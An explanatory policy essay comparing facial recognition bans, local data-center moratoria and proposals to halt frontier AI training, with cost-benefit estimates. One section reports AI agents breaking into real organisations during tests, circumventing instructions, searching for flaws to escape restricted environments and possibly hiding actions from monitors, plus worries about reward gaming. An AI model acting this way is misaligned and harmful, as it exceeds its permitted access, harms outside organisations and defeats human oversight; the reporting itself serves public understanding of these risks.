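Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing pictures of their faces with stored photographs. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to forbid its departments, including the police, to use it. The Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) states that the technology's danger to civil rights outweighs its benefits, and that it would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live "free of continuous government monitoring". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that good oversight would be enough, according to Fortune (2019). The only supervisor to vote against the ban cited public safety, VentureBeat (2019) reported.

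Boston's councillors, who voted unanimously for a ban in June 2020, put more weight on mistakes. Campus Safety's *Boston City Departments Can No Longer Use Facial Recognition* (2020) mentions an MIT study in which programs that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's were wrong up to 35 percent of the time for darker-skinned women. Matching a face to a name is a different task. According to the ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020), the vote came soon after the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom police in Michigan had wrongfully arrested.

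Portland, Oregon, also banned private use. Its council found in *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities* that people should be able to visit public places with "a reasonable assumption of anonymity". This is an argument from consent, since shoppers can't refuse a camera they don't know about.

The European Union chose a narrower ban. Since February 2025, its AI Act has forbidden police to use facial recognition to identify people in real time in public places, except for a few purposes. Each permitted use normally needs approval from a judge or an independent authority, and the member state must first pass a law that allows it. Police may still run recorded video through the software under lighter rules.

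| Place | Who may not use it | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | City departments | District attorney and sheriff, if they certify a need in writing; federally regulated parts of the airport and port |
| Boston | City departments and anyone acting for them | Evidence about a specific crime that others produced without the city asking |
| Portland | City bureaus, and businesses in places open to the public | Unlocking staff devices; finding faces in order to blur them |
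| European Union | Police, in real time, in public places | Finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing imminent attacks, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes |

Error and surveillance are different reasons to ban facial recognition. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people at a stadium, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. If ten wanted people are there and the software spots nine of them, police get 59 alerts, 50 of them for innocent people. Better software would reduce those mistakes, so a council that fears false arrests could lift its ban once the software passed a test. But better software would also make it easier to track everyone, which would give a council that fears constant monitoring more reason to keep its ban.

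### Reversals and workarounds

San Francisco amended its facial recognition ban within seven months. The original text made it illegal for a department to possess the technology, including any phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) lets departments keep such devices if they don't use the function and can't delete it. It also gives the city 30 days to correct a violation before anyone can sue.

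New Orleans and Virginia loosened their restrictions further. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 but began letting police use it for violent crimes in July 2022. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's permission, but a year later it allowed them to use systems that score at least 98 percent on a federal accuracy test. If politicians defend a ban mainly because the technology makes errors, the ban can easily turn into an accuracy standard.

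Police also got around bans that stayed in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run searches for them five times, without finding a match, and that police in Austin, Texas, had done the same more often. In 2025 the Post reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. Boston's ban exempts outside evidence only if nobody in the city asked for it, but it is hard to prove whether another force volunteered a match or was asked for one.

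The bans in the three American cities have nonetheless lasted. In July 2026 the San Francisco Police Department described its ban as still in force, "with limited exceptions", and Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* was still in the city code that year.

The bans seem to have lasted where the police gave up little. Boston's police told the council that they didn't use facial recognition because it wasn't reliable, according to the Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020). Smart Cities Dive reported that the council hurried partly because the police's contract for video software was about to expire. The upgrade would have given the police facial recognition. New Orleans relaxed its ban when its police wanted the technology to investigate violent crime.

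Lawsuits probably helped too. People in Boston can sue the city over a violation, and in Portland a business may owe up to $1,000 for each day it breaks the rules, according to Perkins Coie's *Time to Face the Country's Strictest Facial Recognition Law* (2020).

None of these bans stopped anyone from developing facial recognition, and companies kept improving it. Like the cloning bans, they are a better precedent for forbidding particular uses of AI than for halting training. Forbidding some government uses would help guard against concentration of power, though someone plotting to seize power would look for gaps like San Francisco's exemption for its district attorney and sheriff. As with the searches by other agencies, an official barred from using a model could also ask a contractor or an ally to run it.

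### How many places have halted data centers

Americans have recently adopted halts on data centers much faster than they ever adopted bans on facial recognition. Nobody keeps a complete official list, and counts differ widely.

| Source of the count | Date | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National League of Cities | August 2026 | At least 76 | Places that tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully |
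| GatherGov | Early September 2026 | 295 | Places that adopted or extended a moratorium since January |
| Scripps News | October 2026 | Nearly 500 | Places that passed a moratorium or ban |

The first figure comes from Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), the middle one from Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026), and the last from ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Adhikari works for GatherGov, a company that sells developers information about local meetings, and used an AI model to sort the records. Her headline figure of 632 includes places where officials had only begun a study or introduced a draft.

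A few hundred local halts on data centers is a fair estimate for late 2026. Most are temporary. In North Carolina they ranged from 60 days in Durham to 32 months in Northampton County, and the most common length was one year (apdillon, *Quick Hit*, 2026).

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that voters supported new limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. Several of these measures only limit sites above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, or last 180 days, though some accounts describe all 40 as moratoriums. Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) reports that a week after the vote, Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium although it had no applications for large data centers, and Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its own until June 2027.

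States have been slower than local governments to halt data centers. By March 2026, lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills for a temporary ban, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Maine's legislature passed its bill, but the governor vetoed it because it lacked an exemption for a project at a former mill, the Rockefeller Institute (2026) reported. By September, only New York had a statewide moratorium.

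### Monterey Park, New York and Texas

In Monterey Park, California, a developer wanted to convert a building into a data center, and residents objected for months to its diesel generators, noise and effect on utility costs. The developer withdrew, but the council still asked voters to approve a permanent ban on data centers, partly because a voter-approved ban would be harder to challenge in court. In June 2026, more than 88 percent voted for it. The ban has no exit condition, and only another public vote can undo it.

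New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers above 20 megawatts in June 2026. Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Her order pauses environmental permits for sites of at least 50 megawatts for up to a year while officials write new rules. The order has limited effect because New York had only six planned data centers in February 2026, compared with 287 in Virginia, according to Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026).

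Texas is a more surprising case because its governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted the state as a center of the AI industry. On 3 August 2026 he ordered regulators to stop approving connections to the grid until they had audited every data center project waiting for one, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. The highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid is 91 gigawatts, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026).

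Developers must disclose their tax breaks, owners, expected use of power and water, and plans to limit noise and traffic. Regulators had already asked 377 companies about power and water, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. The pause gives the others a strong reason to answer. Supporters of the federal data center bill make the same argument about leverage, and here companies can easily meet the demand.

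The pause covers every type of data center that needs the main grid, including those for cloud storage and cryptocurrency. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that it leaves out about 50 counties on other grids, such as those around El Paso, and may leave out projects that generate all their own power. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays, but many others aren't covered. The state's agriculture commissioner called the order "all hat and no cattle". Abbott set no end date, and nobody knew how long the audit would take.

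A developer can avoid the pause by installing gas turbines on site. This would protect the grid, Abbott's main concern, but IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* warns that it could put more generators near rural communities.

### Electricity, water and bills

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government research center, estimated in 2024 that data centers of all kinds had used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the national total. It expected their share to reach between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Requests to utilities are a poor guide to what companies will build, because developers often ask for power in several places and then build in one. The 2023 figure is an average of about 20 gigawatts, and the data center requests in Texas alone come to about 21 times that.

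The laboratory estimated that U.S. data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, roughly what 580,000 Americans use at home. That is very little for a country of 340 million. But a site that evaporates a million gallons a day uses as much as about 12,000 people do at home, which could be a serious problem for a small town in a drought. Closed cooling systems need far less water but usually more electricity. The laboratory estimated that generating electricity for data centers used about twelve times as much water as the sites themselves did.

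The most disputed effect of data centers is on electricity bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. A data center then buys another 2 terawatt-hours. If the grid has spare capacity, the same costs are spread over more sales and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility must spend another $400 million a year on new lines and power plants, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. Customers pay more than before only if the added spending exceeds $200 million a year.

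The evidence on whether data centers raise electricity prices is mixed. Lawrence Berkeley and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that average prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew. But the official monitor of the largest American electricity market, which runs from New Jersey to Illinois, estimated that data centers added about $9.3 billion to what customers pay for one year's reserve of generating capacity. A more recent Cornell study found that data centers raised wholesale prices most on grids that were already strained, and that the burden fell hardest on poorer rural households, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Utilities could prevent much of this by charging data centers for the lines and power plants they need.

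### How much planned capacity the halts affect

Nobody seems to have added up the megawatts behind local halts, but the number of sites allows a rough estimate. Pew counted at least 1,500 data centers in development in February 2026, including 170 in Texas and six in New York, which leaves 1,324 elsewhere. The estimate for those has three steps:

1. **Share of places with a halt.** GatherGov says it covers about 9,700 cities and counties. If 295 of them have a halt, that is 3 percent, and if 500 do, it is about 5 percent.
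2. **Concentration.** Officials often act because a developer has applied, so places with halts probably have more than their share of planned sites. The estimate multiplies the share by a factor between 1 and 5.
3. **Projects that escape.** Many halts spare sites that already have approval. The low and middle estimates assume that half escape, and the high estimate assumes that none do.

For Texas, the estimate assumes that the pause affects 50, 75 or 100 percent of planned sites.

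| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of places with a halt | 3% | 4% | 5.1% |
| Concentration factor | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Share of sites that don't escape | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Sites affected outside Texas and New York | 20 | 79 | 340 |
| Sites affected in Texas | 85 | 128 | 170 |
| Sites affected in New York | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Share of all 1,500 planned sites | 7% | 14% | 34% |

The concentration factor is a guess, and outside Texas it affects the estimate more than any other number. The estimate counts sites rather than megawatts. Since many halts apply only to large sites, they probably affect a larger share of capacity than of sites.

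Most of these sites will be delayed rather than cancelled. If 14 percent of them wait a year, the average delay across all planned sites is about 1.7 months. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability. At that rate, better algorithms would let companies do about 17 percent more with the same chips after 1.7 months. So the local halts may slow the growth in computing power slightly, but they fall far short of a training halt.

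Developers can also build elsewhere. When San Marcos, Texas, banned data centers in June 2026, nobody had proposed one inside the city, but developers had proposed at least two just across its border. It is unclear how often blocked projects move, because the trackers record halts but not what developers did next. The National Law Review mentions early signs that existing data centers are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build. The halts are probably causing some scarcity, since this wouldn't happen if developers could always find another site quickly. Scarcity benefits companies that already own data centers, much as a limit on training would benefit whoever already has the strongest model.

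### Local grounds and wider aims

Some supporters of local halts have wider aims. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns on AI policy, offers a guide to local action called *Bans and Moratoriums*. In a CBS News exit poll, voters who think AI does more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data center. Pew found that people have similar views of data centers whether or not they live near one, which means much of the opposition can't come from having one nearby.

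Residents' reasons for opposing a data center don't depend on the wider case for halting AI. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 participants in local campaigns, mostly in the Midwest. Asked who they were up against, many named local officials first and others named developers, while only some mentioned executives promoting superintelligence. The technology companies seemed remote to them.

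Towns have also used the same kind of halt against projects unrelated to AI. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) covers moratoria on renewable energy and battery storage as well as data centers, and its website shows that a few places in Washington state paused cryptocurrency mines in 2018. Noise and heavy water use make a data center or a cryptocurrency mine a nuisance regardless of what its computers do.

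These reasons justify a short pause better than a ban. Cities can set noise limits, require closed cooling systems, or bargain with developers, as St. Louis did for about $15 million in community benefits from one project. A city that hasn't written such rules yet has a good reason to stop approving sites until it has. Social Circle, Georgia, let its moratorium lapse when its rules passed.

That outcome would disappoint a campaigner who wants to slow AI, since data centers can then go ahead under clearer rules. She also can't easily write a different condition for ending the halt. A permanent ban on a lawful use of land would almost certainly fail in court, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), so most places adopt a temporary one with a stated purpose, such as studying the effects. A city council has power over buildings and land, so a judge would probably reject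 a moratorium that lasted until superintelligence was safe.

Campaigners can press for one extension after another. DeKalb County, Georgia, extended its moratorium on new data centers from June 2026 to March 2027. Adhikari notes that courts become sceptical when a study never seems to finish, so repeated extensions could leave residents without the protection they wanted. Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its moratorium soon after a developer sued, and Hill County, Texas, rescinded its own after a developer sued for $100 million.

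The local halts spread quickly because each town can gain by acting alone. Adhikari found that officials or residents in 88 places cited another place's moratorium as a model or trigger. If a developer leaves Monterey Park and builds fifty miles away, the residents get what they wanted, although a shared grid may still raise their electricity bills. But people who fear misuse, war or job loss from AI gain nothing when a training run moves to another state or country.

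## Whether incidents and release decisions favor halting training or restricting deployment

A company usually trains a model, tests it, lets its own staff use it and gives a few customers access before selling it widely or publishing the weights. If a harm can begin only once the public has the model, governments can prevent it by restricting release, without halting training. They need a training halt only if the harm can begin earlier, or if nobody can keep the finished model contained.

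### The stage at which each harm can begin

| Harm | Earliest stage | What this favors |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | General release, when employers and officials hand over work | Limits on delegation, or a ceiling on capability if those limits would fail |
| Biological misuse | Limited access, or training if thieves can reach the weights | Release limits for developers with good security, a training halt for the rest |
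| Power grab | Use inside the company or government that trained the model | Audits and approval before training, or a halt where auditors have no access |
| Great-power war | Training, since a rival may attack an unfinished project | A training halt on both sides |
| Job loss | Limited access, once business customers have the model | Limits on use |
| Lack of consent | Testing, if a test can hurt outsiders | Isolated tests, and a vote before anyone publishes weights |

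The risk of war is the clearest reason to halt training, because war could start before any model is released. Executives trying to seize power wouldn't need to release a model either. Job loss and gradual disempowerment begin only when other people adopt the model, so they justify a training halt only if limits on use are too hard to enforce.

### Models that broke into real organisations during tests

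By late September 2026, four developers had acknowledged that their AI had broken into real organisations' systems, mostly during tests of its hacking ability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases.

| Developer | Who was on the receiving end | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
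| Anthropic | Three organisations it didn't name | Its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
| Meta | One company | Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by an outside firm |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed the intrusions in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them |

OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

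Some of these models circumvented their instructions, which naturally worries people who fear a takeover. But the organisations bore a risk they had never agreed to, and they would have had the same grounds for complaint if every model had obeyed its instructions and its testers had aimed it badly.

Accidents of this kind could also make war more likely. On 28 September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. If specialists with time to investigate can't be sure whose agents are responsible, a government in a crisis could easily guess wrong.

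The incidents are much better evidence about timing than about severity. The table covers eight organisations in total, which is far short of the severe harm needed to make the case for a halt.

The incidents also don't implicate every kind of training. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text and can't act on the outside world. The danger begins when developers let it act, whether in tests, in use by staff, or in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that this stage teaches advanced models to game their rewards and get around guardrails, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

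Isolating models while they act is the obvious remedy and costs far less than a training halt, but whether it will keep working is less certain. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these before it restarted training, and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately reported a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from the monitors.

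If each generation of models is better at finding flaws in the systems that contain it, developers should stop reinforcement learning and testing until outsiders have confirmed that the models are isolated. Pre-training could continue as long as the weights are protected from theft.

Outsiders would need to examine many test runs. If only three of Anthropic's 141,000 runs caused its three intrusions, the rate was one in 47,000. An inspector who sampled 1,000 runs at random would have about a 98 percent chance of missing all three.

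### Models that companies held back

Companies have shown that they can withhold a model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, says that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and that Amodei thought it had probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. The newsletter also says that an unauthorised group gained access to the model the day Anthropic announced it in April. If so, the restriction kept Mythos from the general public for four months but did not keep out all unauthorised users.

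OpenAI restricted access to the most powerful hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios reported. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. These decisions show that a company can stop a release without a law forcing it to. It is unclear whether the restrictions prevented any harm, because nobody can count the attacks that would have happened without them.

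Withholding a model does little to reduce the dangers inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who think AI's power is growing faster than humans' ability to control it. Staff have debated keeping future models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

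Restricting release may make concentration of power worse. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models are far more capable than the ones customers can buy, and one of them helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. A company that kept such a model to itself for years would have the exclusive access that worries Forethought. A release limit therefore needs to include access for outside evaluators and some public bodies, or it will replace a risk of misuse by many people with a risk of misuse by a few.

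### How long a release limit lasts

Suppose one company finishes a model that could help people make weapons and never releases it, while everyone else carries on as before. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and some of the strongest open models are Chinese. So withholding the model would protect people for between four months and a year, after which anyone could download a model about as capable.

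Two things could change that estimate:

- **Copying.** Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. They need a lot of answers, so a withheld model is harder to copy and might keep its lead for longer than a released one.
- **Theft.** If thieves had a 5 percent chance each month of stealing the weights, the chance that they were still secure would be 81 percent after four months and 54 percent after a year.

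A few months is long enough for software companies to fix many of the security holes a new model can find, but much too short for the new American rules on DNA screening to take full effect.

A training halt by the same company would work no better. Its rivals would build a comparable model, probably within months, and the company would have only its existing models to defend itself with.

The comparison changes if every leading developer takes part, including those that publish weights. If they all restricted release but kept training, more and more companies would hold dangerous weights that someone could steal. If they all stopped training at the same ceiling, open models would catch up to it and go no further, so the ceiling would have to be low enough that published weights at that level would be tolerable. This is a good argument for a shared training halt to limit biological misuse,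 but it doesn't support a halt by one company or country.

### What the voluntary pauses stopped

Up to December 2026, the companies' pauses all happened while their rivals kept going. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios. It stopped more training in September, after the research model got onto the internet.

| Pause | What it stopped | What outsiders could check |
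|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September, 11 days | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs to the weaknesses they had found |
| Anthropic, November to January, at least six weeks | Pre-training of its next model | A filing for investors in October mentioned a delay of more than a month, but nobody outside had seen the original date |
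| Anthropic, 14 days after training each frontier model | Use of that model in research on more capable ones | Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work |

The investor filing is the best evidence that Anthropic moved its schedule, because a company that misleads investors in such a document risks being sued. An evaluator with an employee's access could probably also check the dates and computing logs for the 14-day rule. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators but hasn't said they will check this.

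Anthropic's delay of its next model makes sense even without a fear of takeover. Its main purposes were to improve alignment and to protect the weights from theft, and security is much easier to set up before the weights exist. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, but it still announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

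Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research will continue. Both could be right if the delay mainly reduces Anthropic's sales.

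Lifland expects that a 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a rapid rise in AI capability, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. So a two-week limit on how a company uses a model might gain far more time than a six-week delay in pre-training. These estimates are very uncertain and come from his organisation's own model of AI progress, but METR's findings are consistent with them. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason.

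Anyone who wants a slower pace for the sake of workers, auditors or vaccine makers should therefore care more about restricting internal use than about delaying the next large training run.

### Limits that the companies proposed

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles: superintelligence should be limited in how far it can exceed human abilities, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

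Altman and Brockman argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This concern does not depend on a takeover, because it also applies to a minister who approves whatever the ministry's AI proposes. They also complain that OpenAI makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

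One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Roughly, a model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The article adds that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity could therefore miss much of what models learn during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that worries the companies'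 own staff.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, continues his September call for a slowdown but still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Even so, he wants the government to be able to block training, internal use and release when the risk is unacceptable, and to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but he expects constant disputes over how to use it because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China.

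Under Amodei's plan, a government agency could have kept OpenAI's training stopped in September until someone independent had checked the repairs. It isn't clear that anyone outside OpenAI would have had that power under the plan that Altman and Brockman published.

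## Adding several moderate risks into one case

An advocate of a halt can accept that no single danger short of takeover justifies stopping all large training runs for years, and still argue that several of them together do. Similarly, a family might not replace an old boiler just to save fuel, avoid a leak or reduce noise, but might buy a new one to get all three benefits. The argument works for AI if a single halt would reduce each danger and the combined reduction outweighs the halt's drawbacks.

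### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers below are imaginary and only show how the calculation works.

| Catastrophe | Chance without a halt | Share a halt would avert | Points averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that someone causes with a new model | 2% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Seizure of power with AI | 3% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Great-power war over AI | 2% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 5% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
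| Disaster caused with models that already exist | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 14% | | 4.9 |

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap. If the smaller ones could happen only in futures where people also lose their influence, the chance is 5 percent. If no two could happen together, it is 14 percent. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 13.3 percent.

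A halt would avert 4.9 points of the 13.3 percent, so quoting the full figure would overstate its benefit. It would remove little of the risk of a seizure of power, because a government might exempt itself, and none of the risk from existing models.

Even that is slightly too high, because the sum counts twice any future in which the halt would prevent two catastrophes. If the risks are independent, the halt lowers the total risk by 4.5 points, from 13.3 to 8.8 percent. If they overlap completely, it lowers the total risk by only 2 points, from 5 to 3 percent.

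Dangers unrelated to AI reduce the gain further. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that AI should not be judged in isolation, because it adds less danger to a world where biotechnology is already likely to cause a catastrophe. If there were a 50 percent chance that something other than AI would ruin civilisation, the 4.5 points would shrink to about 2.2.

### Subtracting the costs

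A halt can itself cause harm. Enforcing it could lead to war or, as Belrose and Barnett fear, to tyranny. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that if a pause came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. A pause could also cause a recession that makes people fight harder over what is left. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it could increase those dangers.

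Suppose these side effects add 0.3 points of catastrophe risk for each year of a halt, and that people value the benefits delayed each year as much as avoiding another 0.2 points. A four-year halt then does 2 points of harm, which leaves 2.9 of the 4.9-point gain. If the halt averted half as much of each catastrophe, less than half a point would remain, and if it averted a third as much, the halt would do more harm than good. With complete overlap, the gain and the harm would be equal.

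The delayed benefits are hard to value because nobody knows how many lives AI could save. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would eventually cut deaths by 5 percent, and a one-year halt delayed that by a year, about 3 million more people would die. Lowering the probability of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by 4.9 percentage points would save 4.9 million lives on average, so a one-year halt that did this would be worthwhile, but a two-year halt that lowered the risk no further would not. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the same reduction would save about 400 million lives on average.

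Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that superintelligence could raise their average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it would then lengthen the average life even with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone (0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years). His later models also allow for safety progress and for people who value extra centuries less, and the best delay in them is usually a few years at most. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity.

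Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent. When a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people would quote the paper's calculations to support racing, Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse its narrow moral view, all things considered. That view leaves out everyone not yet born, so it is a poor basis for accepting a risk of extinction. The omission matters less for a war or pandemic that most people would survive, because most of the harm then falls on people alive now.

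*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues nearly the opposite, that AI's benefits could justify the risk of extinction only if that risk were negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century. By that standard, a single 2 percent risk of extinction this century is 2,000 times too high, so an advocate of a halt doesn't need to add other risks to it. But the argument depends on extinction being permanent. Adding up risks matters most for harms that people could survive, and AI's benefits count for much more when weighed against those.

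### Whether halting AI means halting growth

Opponents of a halt also argue that it would amount to halting growth. Advocates can claim to favor technology with one exception, but only while AI is a small part of the economy. If AI learns to replace most human labor, it may drive nearly all innovation, and stopping it would then be like stopping electricity in 1880.

Even a short halt could have a large cost. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 5 percent a year. A halt that postponed this by two years would leave people about 6 percent poorer at every later date than without the halt. If AI would raise growth to 20 percent, they would be about 28 percent poorer.

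One reply is that companies would keep adopting existing models during a training halt, so some of the growth would still happen. The amount is uncertain, partly because robots that can do manual work also need large training runs.

A better reply is that explosive growth may depend on AI taking control. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) expect growth to explode only if AI makes the main decisions, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold it back. They count a voluntary handover of decisions as a takeover too. Anyone who includes explosive growth among the losses from a halt should therefore accept a higher figure for gradual disempowerment, and anyone who assumes that people will stay in charge should leave that growth out.

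Extra growth also matters less as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner ask how large a risk of extinction a planner would accept for faster growth, which depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose AI would raise consumption from 10 to 100 times the subsistence level. If the value of consuming C is log C, the increase doubles the value of being alive, and the planner would accept up to a 50 percent risk. If the value is 1 − 1/C, which can never exceed 1, it rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, and the planner would accept at most 9 percent. Growiec and Prettner prefer the second kind of function, which fits most studies of how people treat risk. They therefore think a planner might prefer to forgo such AI if its extinction risk couldn't be reduced to zero.

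The same tension exists for science as a whole. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the gains from a year of science with the dangers that new knowledge might bring. It finds that a year's pause in science would lose more than it gained, whether the danger is estimated by experts or by superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The added risk would have to be about 3.4 times what the experts expect for a pause to break even. If the dangerous period has already begun, a pause is never worthwhile. A halt to frontier AI would stop much less science, so it could be worthwhile at a lower level of danger. The comparison is still a reason to exempt specialised models for medicine.

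The argument from growth is strong against a permanent halt at the level of today's models but much weaker against a halt of two or three years, because most of the growth would still happen.

### How the length of the halt changes the result

The 4.9 points assume that the halt lasts long enough for governments and researchers to finish their preparations. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains why the preparations matter by separating two kinds of danger. State hazard builds up each month that people use a model of a given ability, and step hazard comes from moving to a stronger one. A training halt stops step hazard while it lasts, but step hazard returns in full afterwards unless someone has made the next step safer. State hazard continues during the halt. Gan is writing about loss of control, but the distinction applies equally to misuse.

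Suppose preparations avert half of the 4.9 points in the first two years, half of the rest in the next two, and so on. The table also shows a slower case, in which each halving takes ten years.

| Length of halt | Points averted | Cost at 0.5 a year | Net gain | Net gain if preparations are slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 years | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
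| 10 years | 4.7 | 5.0 | −0.3 | −2.6 |

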